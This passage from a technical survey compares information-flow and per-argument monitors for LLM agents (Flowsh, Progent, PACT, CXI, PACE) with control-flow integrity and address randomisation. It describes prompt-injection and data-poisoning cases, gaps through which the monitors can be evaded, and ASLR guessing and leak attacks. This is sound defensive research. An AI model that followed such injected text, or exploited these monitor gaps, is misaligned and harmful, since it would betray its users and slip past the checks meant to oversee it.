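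Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox that can reach files and the network only through monitored routes. The command starts with the label of the agent's context. Whenever it opens a file or contacts a server, Flowsh joins that source's label to the command's label. Flowsh holds back all changes to files until the command has finished, then checks them together against the policy. It checks network requests before they leave, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it. If a change to a file violates the policy, a person can approve or reject the changes. If Flowsh blocks a network request, the agent has to ask for approval and try again. Flowsh also stores a label with every file the command changed, so a file that contains untrusted text is still marked as untrusted when the agent opens it in another session.

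Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, on 17 tasks involving mail, calendars, documents and code, and on 19 attacks. They assumed that the attacker controlled the model's entire output as soon as the attacker's text appeared in its input. This assumption is as pessimistic as the threat model behind the CFI theorem, and it means that the results do not depend on the model's own resistance to injection. The results below are for runs with no one to approve exceptions.

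| Set-up | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that permits everything | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox modelled on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |
| Read-only sandbox with little network access | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |

With someone available to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the tasks and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. The permissive sandbox completed 96.1%, but would have needed 6.7 approvals per completed task if a person had to confirm every action it could not guarantee was safe. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh reduced approvals by a factor of 22.5, but the share of completed tasks fell from 77.5% to 67.8%.

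The approver in these tests was ideal and rejected exactly the calls the attack had influenced. Real people are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests may help. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first request Flowsh made was for the attack itself, but Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions with Flowsh.

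### Rules for each tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit rules instead of labels. A rule names a tool, states conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows, the same default as in CFI.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. In the researchers' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. At first, only finding that email is justified, so the only rule allows a search for it. The list includes summarising recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. To continue, the agent needs permission to read mail, look up the account and post to it. One of the recent emails contains a stranger's request to forward the whole inbox, which would need permission to send mail.

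Alice's list and the stranger's request both reach the agent as the text of an email, and both call for new permissions. Progent has a language model propose changes to the rules, and that model may read the email first, so a stranger could influence the policy that is supposed to restrain the agent. This resembles a program that rewrites its own code while it runs, which CFI rules out by assuming that code memory is not writable.

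Progent's answer is to let the model remove permissions but not add them. If $A(P)$ is the set of all tool calls that the policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change to the rules needs approval unless a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, shows that it permits no new calls for any combination of arguments. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if a stranger has complete control over the model that writes the rules. The stranger might still get that model to delete permissions the user needs. The solver also cannot distinguish Alice's list from the stranger's request, since both would enlarge the set, so someone has to decide whether to approve each change.

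On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's usefulness. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. This in effect switched off the guarantee, so the 1.0% figure does not depend on it. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion of permissions. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few of them to check.

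Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates the rules, and these raised the success rate only slightly. In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles. They used eight user tasks from each of three environments and ran everything three times.

| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
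|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that presented the attacker's action as harmless, so that the model would add it to the rules. On average, it succeeded less often than the fixed attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not try optimised attacks or attacks that use only permitted tools, and they left out the travel tasks because the small model often got stuck in long loops.

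*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from a broader test of five defences that had held the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Adaptive attacks regained some success against all of them except Progent. This is still much less scrutiny than filters and trained models have received.

### What breaks the guarantee

Each of these guarantees depends on someone getting the labels or rules right. The systems trust the user's message, but users paste in text that strangers wrote. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The tests of Flowsh also treated everything from public package repositories as trusted, so a malicious package from one of them would not have made the context untrusted. Flowsh gives all data from one server the same label, which is awkward for a site such as GitHub that hosts both a company's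 own code and comments from anyone.

The monitor also has to cover every route by which the agent can act. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, but it then misses any tool built into the agent itself. Tools that only read can also send data out, because reading a web page sends a request to someone's server, and the address can contain data. Progent's main test on AgentDojo allowed all non-sensitive reading tools without further checks. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki. Flowsh therefore treats every request as an outgoing message. It also blocks the routes it cannot monitor, so it cannot support programs that keep running in the background. This limitation caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench.

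A dishonest supplier could also put instructions for the planner in a tool's description, and FIDES and Flowsh trust these descriptions. Girrens and Wang offer a mode in which the planner works without the descriptions and the software looks for suitable tools afterwards, but the software often fails to find a match.

Labels can also miss implicit flows, where data influences a choice without being copied. Suppose the user says, "If my landlord has written, text my flatmate 'call me'." The user chose both the recipient and the words of the text, so both are trusted. But a stranger who imitates the landlord can still cause the text to be sent, and anyone who sees the text learns something about the inbox. The isAdmin example is similar because the attacker's data selects between two branches that the graph permits.

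FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which rules out direct copying of secrets but not inferences from the sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger property, non-interference, because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. CaMeL can also leak secrets through such inferences, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels. SPA is stricter. It adds the label of a branch's condition to every step inside the branch, so it would reject the plan about the landlord if sending a text required trusted input.

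The hardest tasks are those in which the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. Once FIDES has shown the file to the planner, the context is untrusted and the planner can no longer call most banking tools. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. A yes-or-no answer helps with simple conditions, and a person can approve the rest. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area, because approval requests tire the user and the attacker can deceive the user into approving. These tasks are also the most exposed when nothing blocks them. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user had let the content the agent read determine its actions.

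None of these systems protects the summary from a stranger who asks only to be featured more prominently in it. The monitor can also apply its rules correctly and still allow a harmful call. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that data can cross a boundary it should not cross even when each call matches the user's intent.

### The cost in usefulness

Reported losses in task completion range from slight to severe. CaMeL lowered completion on AgentDojo by seven percentage points. SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. It stopped every attack of the type tested, but mostly by rejecting plans in which a tool's output fed into a more sensitive action. Many ordinary tasks need such plans. Progent's losses were small with GPT-4o, but with Qwen2.5-7B the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each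 task needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

AgentDojo probably understates how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence can look both safe and useful by holding the agent to its first plan. They built 60 longer tasks, with an average of 7.1 steps instead of 3.5. Each requires a change of plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Progent also did much worse, because it is harder to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

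Part of the loss comes from labels that are more cautious than necessary. If a context contains twenty emails and a decision depends on only one of them, the decision still gets the labels of all twenty. *Sightline* (2026) calls this excess "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced a call. But the estimate can be wrong, so a monitor that drops a label based on such an estimate no longer offers a guarantee against every attacker.

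Better models will recover another part of the lost tasks, as o1 did for FIDES by not confusing variable names, but they cannot recover tasks that the policy forbids. With GPT-6.2 Sol and no approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. In 18 of the 21 failures, Flowsh had blocked a network request or tool call that it would have referred to a human approver if there had been one.

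## Permitted actions with arguments chosen by an attacker

A fixed plan or a tool policy limits which calls an agent makes, but an attacker who chooses the arguments of a permitted call can still misuse it. Suppose the user asks the mail agent to summarise the unread mail and send the summary to an accountant, whose address the agent looks up in the inbox. If the agent takes a false address from a stranger's message, it still reads, summarises and sends in the planned order, but the summary goes to the stranger.

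### Attacks that change only data

Programs have the same weakness. CFI cannot detect the data-only attack on the isAdmin variable, for example. In 2005, the year CFI got its name, Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* that many real file-transfer, remote-login and web servers were vulnerable to such attacks, and predicted that attackers would turn to them once defences protected control flow.

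Castro, Costa and Harris (2006), in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, proposed a counterpart to CFI for data. Their method has three steps:

1. Before the program runs, the compiler works out which instructions could have written each value that the program reads.
2. At each write, added code records in a table which instruction wrote to that place in memory.
3. At certain reads, added code looks up the last writer and raises an exception if the compiler's analysis did not include it.

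If $\text{writer}(a)$ is the last instruction that wrote to address $a$, and $\text{allowed}(r)$ is the set that the compiler computed for the read $r$, the check is

$$\text{writer}(a) \in \text{allowed}(r)$$

In one example, a program keeps reading packets from the network until one passes a login check, and then processes that packet. A variable called `authenticated` is set to 0 on line 1 and to 1 on line 8, so its allowed set of writers is {1, 8}. If an oversized packet overwrites the variable, the last writer is the routine that reads packets, which is not in the set, so the program stops the next time it reads the variable. CFI would have let the program continue, because leaving the loop and processing the packet is a legal path.

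The compiler's analysis must include every instruction that could supply the value, and may also include some that never could. As with a coarse control-flow graph, this imprecision lets some attacks through but causes no false alarms. The 2006 analysis did not distinguish the fields of a data structure, so it could miss an overflow from one field into another. *Field-sensitive Data Flow Integrity* (2023) later refined the design.

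Castro and colleagues assume an attacker who can write anywhere in memory, so they also have to protect the table of writers and the checks themselves. Every write includes a test that its target lies outside the table, and the checks cover return addresses and function pointers so that an attacker cannot jump past the checks. With this bookkeeping, average slowdowns on computation-heavy benchmarks ranged from 44% to 103%, compared with 16% for CFI in its 2005 tests. A web server's response time rose by only 0.1%, but its peak throughput fell by 23%.

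Data-flow integrity identifies the last writer of a value but does not check whether the value is correct. This is enough to stop a packet from setting a login flag, because the routine that handles packets is not allowed to write to that flag. It would do little for an agent, because the model is the last writer of every argument in a tool call, whether it supplies the true address or a false one. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that exploit the lack of separation between trusted and untrusted data in an agent's context. A defence therefore has to track which sources influenced the model when it wrote the argument.

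### Provenance for single arguments

The integrity labels described in the previous section record influence from untrusted data, and a policy can apply them to each argument separately. This matters because a legitimate tool becomes unsafe when its parameters come from untrusted values, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The task requires the page to determine the body of the email, but the page must not determine the recipient.

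Suppose an agent is asked to send someone a summary of a web page. Fan and colleagues prove that no rule that assigns a single trust level to the whole call can allow the summary and also stop the page from choosing the recipient. A rule that blocks calls influenced by the page blocks the summary, and a rule that allows them also allows a call whose recipient came from the page. They count FIDES among the systems with this flaw, although FIDES can already require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body.

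Their own monitor, PACT, gives every argument one of six roles. A *target* is a destination, a *command* is something to execute, and a *credential* is a secret. *Content* is text to pass on, a *selector* picks out an object, and a *control* changes how the tool behaves. Each role requires a minimum trust level. When values are combined, the result gets the lowest trust level among them, as with integrity labels, and PACT keeps a list of all their sources, so an address does not become trustworthy by passing through several tools. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also records the source of each argument, and treats unidentified sources as hostile.

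PACT made no mistakes on 17 test scenarios when the correct roles and sources were supplied by hand. In practice, software has to infer both, and on 20 real tools it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. Wrong roles mostly made PACT block harmless calls, while wrong sources mainly affected tasks in which web content ended up in an email, the case PACT was designed for.

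On AgentDojo, PACT blocked every attack against agents built on the three strongest of five models. Without a defence, though, only one of the benchmark's 27 attack goals succeeded against each of two agents, and only three against the third, which used GPT-4o-mini. For that agent, PACT reduced the share of tasks completed from 59.8% to 46.4%.

Some arguments do not fit a single role. A parameter called "query" may hold harmless text in one tool, identify a record in another and contain a database command in a third. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a web address specifies a destination and can also carry data to it. OpenAI's Safe Url check looks for information from the conversation that a request would send to a third party. If it finds any, the system either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the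 request and has the agent try another way.

### Authority for the value, the effect and the call

Even when every argument has a suitable source, untrusted text may have caused the agent to make the call, or to make it twice. Fan and colleagues leave out attacks in which the model chooses a dangerous tool and fills in trusted values. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro, also covers these attacks. Before a tool call takes effect, the paper's system, CXI, checks the values in the call's important fields, the effect the tool would have, and the call as an event.

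CXI calls the fields that select, authorise or direct an action protected fields. They include the tool's name, the recipient, the file path and any record of approval. The central rule is

$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D_{\text{authorised}} \to X$$

where $W$ is writable context (anything that an attacker could have written or influenced), $X$ is a protected field, and $D$ is a typed release. A typed release is a permit for one checked value to enter one named field. The model may propose the value, but only trusted code can issue the release, after it has converted the value to a standard form and checked it against the policy. A similar rule applies to the decision to make the call.

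The agent may also copy untrusted text as opaque data into a comment or the body of a message, where the text has no authority over the current action. If another agent later reads the comment, the text counts as writable context again.

Some arguments look like data but, like code, can alter what other software does. Examples are a patch (a set of changes to a program's source), a database command and a build configuration. For these, CXI requires exact-effect authorisation. An adapter, which is trusted code written for the tool, computes what the tool would do with the argument. For a patch, the effect is the exact changes to each file in a particular version of the code. A validator then accepts or rejects that effect. Applying the same patch to another version would need a new authorisation.

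Permission for the call comes from a capability, a token that the system can spend only once. It applies to a specified tool and operation and sets limits on retries and timing. A manifest, a record of the whole proposed action, ties everything together. The check has six steps:

1. Convert the proposed call to a standard form and write the manifest.
2. Check that every protected field has a trusted source or a valid release.
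3. Check that the effect matches an authorised one.
4. Find a capability that covers this manifest.
5. Spend the capability and issue a lease, which permits one execution.
6. Run the call with that lease.

For a manifest $m$, the guarantee is

$$\text{Admit}(m) \Rightarrow \text{Fields}(m) \wedge \text{Effects}(m) \wedge \text{Invoke}(m)$$

so CXI admits an action only if all three checks succeeded for that same action. Each authorisation contains a digest, a short fingerprint computed from what it covers. Any later change to the action alters the digest, and the call fails. This closes the gap that CFI closes by copying a jump's destination into a protected register: nobody can change the action between the check and its execution.

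CXI must also track what influenced each protected field, as well as where its characters came from. If a stranger's text led the model to pick a tool, the choice counts as untrusted even if the tool's name came from a trusted list. One way to avoid such influence is to generate protected fields separately. With an open model, the software can produce each field from a fresh prompt that contains only trusted information and the releases valid for that field. A faster version keeps the shared prompt but completely blocks attention from the field to untrusted tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rings only penalise it. With a commercial model, one call can extract facts from the untrusted text, and another can write the protected fields without that text in its prompt. The developer controls each call's input but cannot inspect what happens inside the provider's system.

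### A build log

Santos-Grueiro's running example is a coding agent that reads the log of a failed build (the automatic process that compiles and tests a program). The agent needs the log to find the fault, but an attacker may have influenced its contents. CXI therefore treats each piece of the log according to where the agent would use it.

| Taken from the log | Proposed use | Decision | Reason |
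|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the failing file | File to edit | Allowed after a check | A release can cover a valid path for this field |
| The same path | Target of the next build | Refused | The release covers only the file to edit |
| Name of a database tool | Choice of tool | Refused | The tool must come from the task and trusted policy |
| The word "approved" | Approval of the change | Refused | Approval must come from a trusted record |
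| A request to try again | A second write | Refused | The first write spent the capability |
| The line with the error | Quotation in a comment | Allowed | The text has no authority there |

Before releasing the path, trusted code looks it up in the agent's copy of the project and rejects anything outside the permitted folders, including links that lead outside them. This limits the attacker's choice but may not remove it. If the path in the log is for the wrong file and the policy permits edits to that file, the check accepts it. CFI had a similar limit in the sorting program, where an attacker could swap one comparison function for another with the same label.

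An ordinary format check would not catch the false approval, because "approved" is a valid entry for an approval field. In a test of 192 cases, checking only the format ruled out malicious tools but let untrusted text fill protected fields in every case.

The single-use capability prevents CXI from admitting the same call twice, and CXI admitted no duplicates in ten tests of faults such as repeated or mismatched requests. However, a network failure can leave the agent unsure whether an outside service has already acted. Preventing a duplicate action then depends on the service recognising the repeated request.

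### Zero escapes and 231 completed tasks

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 720 AgentDojo episodes, which used 1,739 model calls, and on 400 episodes in which an agent worked on a code repository. Neither test produced an escape, which he defines as an action that runs without authority for a protected field, for its effect or for the call.

In one set of 300 adversarial cases, open models had to choose between an authorised action and one that used untrusted text directly. They chose the unauthorised action 196 times. A prompt that explained the rules for each field reduced this to 67, and the gate stopped those.

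The count of escapes measures whether the gate enforces its policy. If a validator wrongly accepts a harmful patch, the patch has authority, so running it does not count as an escape. The AgentDojo count also covers fewer actions than the number of episodes suggests, because the episodes were split among six set-ups and CXI's full check admitted 204 actions. In the repository test, an action ran in 266 episodes. Even if those actions had been a random sample of all the actions an agent might propose, zero escapes would be consistent with a true escape rate of about 1%.

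The test cases were fixed before the models' outputs were scored. A real attacker wouldn't choose cases at random, but could study the gate, look for a misclassified field or a validator that accepts too much, and then exploit that gap every time. Repeating the fixed cases would not show how hard such a gap is to find.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did try an adaptive attack on PACE, a similar monitor that also checks each call just before it runs. They took 30 cases from AgentDojo in which the attacker's goal lay outside what the user had authorised, and a search program revised the injection over up to 50 episodes per case. The attack succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none against PACE. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate against PACE extends to 11.4%, and applies only to that search on similar cases. On the full benchmark, with the agent running on another model,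 gpt-5.6-luna, the most successful type of fixed attack reached its goal against PACE 8.1% of the time.

Li and colleagues prove that a strict version of PACE blocks certain paths from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, provided that the tools' descriptions represent those paths. But to keep the agent useful, all of their experiments used a looser version that can restore a call after the path check has blocked it. In one comparison on AgentDojo tasks, the path check alone reduced completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the full looser system completed 67.2%.

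CXI's own record on usefulness is mixed. The 400 repository episodes ended as follows.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The software could not parse the model's output as an action | 73 |
| The action was readable, but its effect had no authorisation | 61 |
| The authorised action ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

The agent thus completed 58% of the tasks, so the gate's zero does not come from refusing everything. When an action ran, it completed the task 87% of the time, so most failures occurred before any action ran. The 73 unreadable outputs may be due more to the models than to CXI. The 61 unauthorised effects could be unsafe proposals that the gate rightly refused, or good ones that a validator was too narrow to accept, and the totals do not separate the two. Santos-Grueiro gives no completion rate for the same episodes without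 the gate, so the 231 completions cannot show how much CXI reduces usefulness. For AgentDojo he reports 199 safe completions across all six set-ups, which does not give a rate for CXI either.

### What validators and policy authors have to get right

CFI gets most of its policy from an analysis of the program, but people have to write the policy for CXI, and the gate enforces whatever they decide, including their mistakes. They have to classify every field of every tool, decide which releases may fill each field, and write a validator for each kind of effect.

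The policies in Santos-Grueiro's tests covered 149 fields across 24 places where an agent could cause an effect. An initial audit found 18 problems, nine of high severity. Some policies had missed arguments that act like code, and others accepted approval in ordinary language. A revised version passed the audit. Santos-Grueiro wrote these policies for a system he had designed, so he knew what to look for, and he warns that policies written by others would need their own review.

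Whether a field is harmless can depend on software that the policy's author does not control. On some code-hosting sites, for example, a comment that looks like inert text can contain a command that starts a bot. CXI treats a field as inert only if the adapter demonstrates that nothing downstream acts on it, but a bot added later can invalidate that demonstration.

Patches are the hardest for the validator to check. It can confirm that a patch changes only permitted files, leaves the automatic tests switched on and adds no installation scripts. CXI is not designed to address the much larger question of whether the new code is correct. Santos-Grueiro examined the final state of 40 tasks that had passed every check at the gate. In 29, the result met the task's requirements without further review. The other 11 needed a person to look at problems such as missing tests, doubtful evidence or the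 scope of an approval.

### Harm through text alone

Some attacks succeed without any unauthorised action. For example, the stranger may ask only that a message appear at the top of the inbox summary. Every argument then has the right source, because the summary is supposed to come from the mail. Fan and colleagues say that PACT's guarantee does not cover harmful text in a permitted content field, and CXI does not cover the effects of opaque text on the people and systems that later read it.

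The attacker's text need not contain an instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gives the example of a website that sells airline tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for cheap tickets should buy there if the promise is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. A filter cannot distinguish the two cases by their wording, and a provenance label records only that the claim came from the website.

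To measure the risk, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked each model whether to include the document in a summary for the user. The models included it in 61.7% to 98.3% of cases, and included appeals from fake charities almost every time. When they also received a sentence refuting the document and a warning about its source, eight models rejected every document, but the worst still included 31.7%. Newer models have since replaced these models.

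Those refutations and warnings were written for the test, so the result shows what a model can do when given a correct fact-check. An agent would have to find one itself, and Schlichtkrull notes that the best automatic systems correctly verify only 60% to 65% of real claims. All 60 cases were attacks, so the test did not measure how often the same warnings would make a model reject a true document. Schlichtkrull recommends caution about letting agents make payments, even with fact-checking.

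A small amount of planted text can influence a long report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three systems that gather web pages and write a report from them. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of what the systems retrieved, but when they retrieved it, the text affected what the report mentioned in 29.7% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the system.

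Companies already try to bias recommendations. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 real businesses had used 50 different prompts to try to make AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. Most of the prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Their success varied between assistants and over time. Clicking such a button puts the company's words in the user's own message, which most of the defences in the previous section treat as trusted. A monitor could require confirmation before the assistant stores anything in its memory, but this check would not cover later biased recommendations, which are only text in a reply.

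Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance director who, weeks after clicking one of these buttons, asks an assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that planted the preference, and the director's firm signs a contract worth millions. The agent only answered a question. If a second agent had read the recommendation and placed the order, CXI would have treated the text as untrusted and could have prevented it from determining the supplier. No such check applies when a person reads the recommendation, and that person usually has no record of where the preference came from.

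## How address randomisation protects programs

Address randomisation (ASLR) hides the addresses an attacker needs to make a transfer of control useful. It does not fix the memory error or block any transfer, whereas CFI and the agent monitors modelled on it restrict what can happen next even if the attacker knows everything about the system. *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa, 2015) explains that defences like ASLR depend on a secret seed, the random value that determines the layout. As with encryption, the method can be public as long as the seed stays secret.

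### What moves, and when

An attacker who reuses existing code needs its address. If every copy of a program has the same layout, the attacker can find that address on one machine and use it on all the others. Instances of OSv, a small operating system that runs a single application, had nearly identical layouts until Wollman and Hastings randomised the positions of the application and its stacks (*Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, 2026).

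PaX, a set of security patches for Linux and an early source of ASLR, is based on the observation that most attacks require knowing addresses in advance. According to *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004), PaX picks a random offset for each of three areas of memory when a program starts. The first area contains the program's own code and fixed data, the second contains shared libraries and the heap (memory the program requests as it runs), and the third is the stack. Everything within an area moves by the same amount.

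On a 32-bit processor, PaX randomises only 16 bits of the library area's starting address, which gives 65,536 possible positions. The lowest 12 bits cannot vary because a library has to start at the beginning of a memory page, and each page is 4,096 ($2^{12}$) bytes long. PaX also does not randomise the top four bits, so that large blocks of memory still fit.

### How many guesses an attacker needs

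Suppose the attacker needs one address and the layout has $n$ bits of entropy, which gives $N = 2^n$ equally likely positions. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess, and the right position is equally likely to come anywhere on the list. The expected number of guesses is

$$E_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1 + 2 + \dots + N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2} \approx 2^{n-1}$$

If the program picks a new layout after every guess, earlier failures tell the attacker nothing. Each guess succeeds with probability $1/N$ and otherwise puts the attacker back at the start, so

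$$E_{\text{new}} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) E_{\text{new}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_{\text{new}} = N = 2^n$$

With 16 bits of entropy, an attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average against a fixed layout and 65,536 against one that changes after every guess. Re-randomisation therefore helps as much as one extra bit of entropy, and changing the layout more than once between guesses adds nothing. An attacker who makes 65,536 different guesses against a fixed layout is certain to succeed, but the same number of guesses against a changing layout has about a 37% chance of failing entirely.

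The right formula depends on how the program handles a crash. The Apache web server that Shacham and colleagues studied passes connections to child processes, which inherit the parent's layout. A wrong guess crashes one child, and the parent replaces it with another that has the same layout. A server that runs as a single process must restart after a crash, which gives it a new layout.

Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, express the protection as a bound, in the style of a cryptographic proof. If the layout changes after each guess and $V$ addresses are valid targets, the probability of success within $q$ guesses is at most

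$$\frac{q \cdot V}{2^n}$$

With 28 bits of randomness, one valid target and 1,000 guesses, an attacker's chance of success is at most about 1 in 268,000. This bound holds for any guessing strategy, but only if the attacker has no other way to learn the layout.

### A 32-bit server in 2004

Shacham and colleagues tested PaX on an Apache server that also had non-executable data. The then-current version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one similar to a flaw in a commercial add-on. Their attack had to guess only the 16-bit offset of the library area. In ten trials, it took control of the server in 216 seconds on average, with times ranging from 29 to 810 seconds.

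"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" estimates that 20 bits is the most a 32-bit system can practically randomise without major changes to its memory management. The attack would then take 16 times as long, or about an hour at the same speed. Shuffling the functions within each library when compiling it could add another 10 to 12 bits, but the order would stay the same until someone recompiled the library, and any user of the machine could discover it.

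They mainly recommended moving to 64-bit processors, where they expected at least 40 bits to be available for randomisation. At their attack's rate of about 150 guesses a second, guessing 40 bits would take more than a century on average. Programs running in 32-bit mode on a 64-bit machine would get no extra protection.

### Entropy on 64-bit systems

Desktop systems have moved to 64 bits but still have less than 40 bits of entropy. On the Intel-type processors in most PCs, programs can usually use only 47 bits of an address. Twelve of those bits give the position within a page, which leaves at most 35 to randomise. Apple's M1 processor has larger pages, which leave 33.

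*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured how much of this range operating systems use. The researchers recorded where each system placed about 60 objects in memory, over millions of runs and thousands of restarts. The table gives the estimated entropy in bits.

| System | Program code | Large libraries | Main stack | When libraries move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 | Each time a program starts |
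| Linux 6.4 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | Each time a program starts |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 28.2 | When the computer starts |
| macOS 13 on M1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 12.0 | When the computer starts |

Windows randomises the stack well, but it gives much less entropy to the addresses of program code and libraries, which code-reuse attacks need most. Those addresses also stay the same until the next restart, so an attacker who can already run a program on the machine can see where the libraries are.

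The researchers assumed a realistic speed of 300 guesses a second, at which $2^{20}$ guesses take about an hour and $2^{30}$ take about 41 days. They also attacked Linux 6.4 through a known flaw in an older version of a system tool. The large library they needed had 19 bits of entropy and moved to a new address on every attempt, so the formula predicts 524,288 guesses. Over 500 runs, the attack took an average of 555,765 guesses and just under 33 minutes.

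A Linux change meant to improve performance reduced the entropy of large libraries' addresses. The kernel now places any library of at least 2 megabytes ($2^{21}$ bytes) at a multiple of 2 megabytes, so the lowest 21 bits of its starting address are fixed instead of the lowest 12. In *ASLRn't*, zolutal reported this loss in 64-bit programs and found that large libraries in 32-bit programs had no randomisation left.

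Krause (2024), in *Toolchain Necromancy*, traced another cause of lost entropy to old build tools. For years, a standard Linux tool marked the programs it built as needing 2-megabyte alignment. This was harmless while the system ignored the marking, but newer kernels and system libraries apply it. Old programs therefore lost entropy without anyone changing them, and they stay weakened until someone rebuilds them. Krause found affected files in the Linux versions of Slack and VMware's software.

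Krause works on grsecurity, a hardened version of Linux that includes PaX. Grsecurity's *PaXtest release* compares it with Debian. Ordinary libraries had 28 bits of randomisation on Debian and 33 on grsecurity, while large ones had 19 and 24. Grsecurity's developers were testing their own product, but their Debian figures agree closely with the independent measurements. A later kernel patch restored some randomisation for large libraries in 32-bit programs on 64-bit systems. According to Openwall (2024), the patch did not help on purely 32-bit systems.

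Operating-system kernels also randomise their own memory, and this too can fail unnoticed. On 64-bit Arm processors, Linux was supposed to randomise its linear map, the region through which the kernel reaches physical memory. Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) reports that the map's position had not varied for some time, and that the kernel no longer supports randomising it. In January 2026 developers discussed a patch to restore the randomisation. Jenkins (2026), in *[RFC PATCH] arm64* supported the idea because much of the memory the kernel allocates remains predictable even when the kernel's own position in physical memory is random.

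### What one leaked address reveals

Entropy limits how well an attacker can guess, but it gives no protection if the program discloses an address. Some memory errors let an attacker read memory, including stored pointers, which are addresses. Randomisation moves a library as a whole, so the distances between its functions stay the same. If one function comes 4,000 bytes after another, anyone who learns the address of the first can add 4,000 to get the second. One leaked address therefore reveals the location of everything in the library, whether its position had 16 random bits or 35.

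A leaked address from one region of memory can also help an attacker find another region. *The Illusion of Randomness* measures this with correlation entropy, the number of random bits in the distance between two objects. On Linux, the addresses of the program's code and its heap each have about 28.8 random bits, but the distance between them has only 13, because the system places the heap a limited distance after the code. At 300 guesses a second, finding the code would take more than 18 days on average without a leak, but about 27 seconds with a leaked heap address.

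Re-randomisation helps more against leaked addresses than against guessing, since a leaked address stops being useful once the layout changes. Finer randomisation also helps, because when functions move separately, one address reveals less about the others. But an attacker who can keep reading a running program's memory may still find enough code to reuse. Monrose and Yao (2020) note that such attacks bypass most fine-grained schemes. To stop them, a program would have to change its layout before the attacker found enough code, so how often it must re-randomise depends on how fast the attacker can read.

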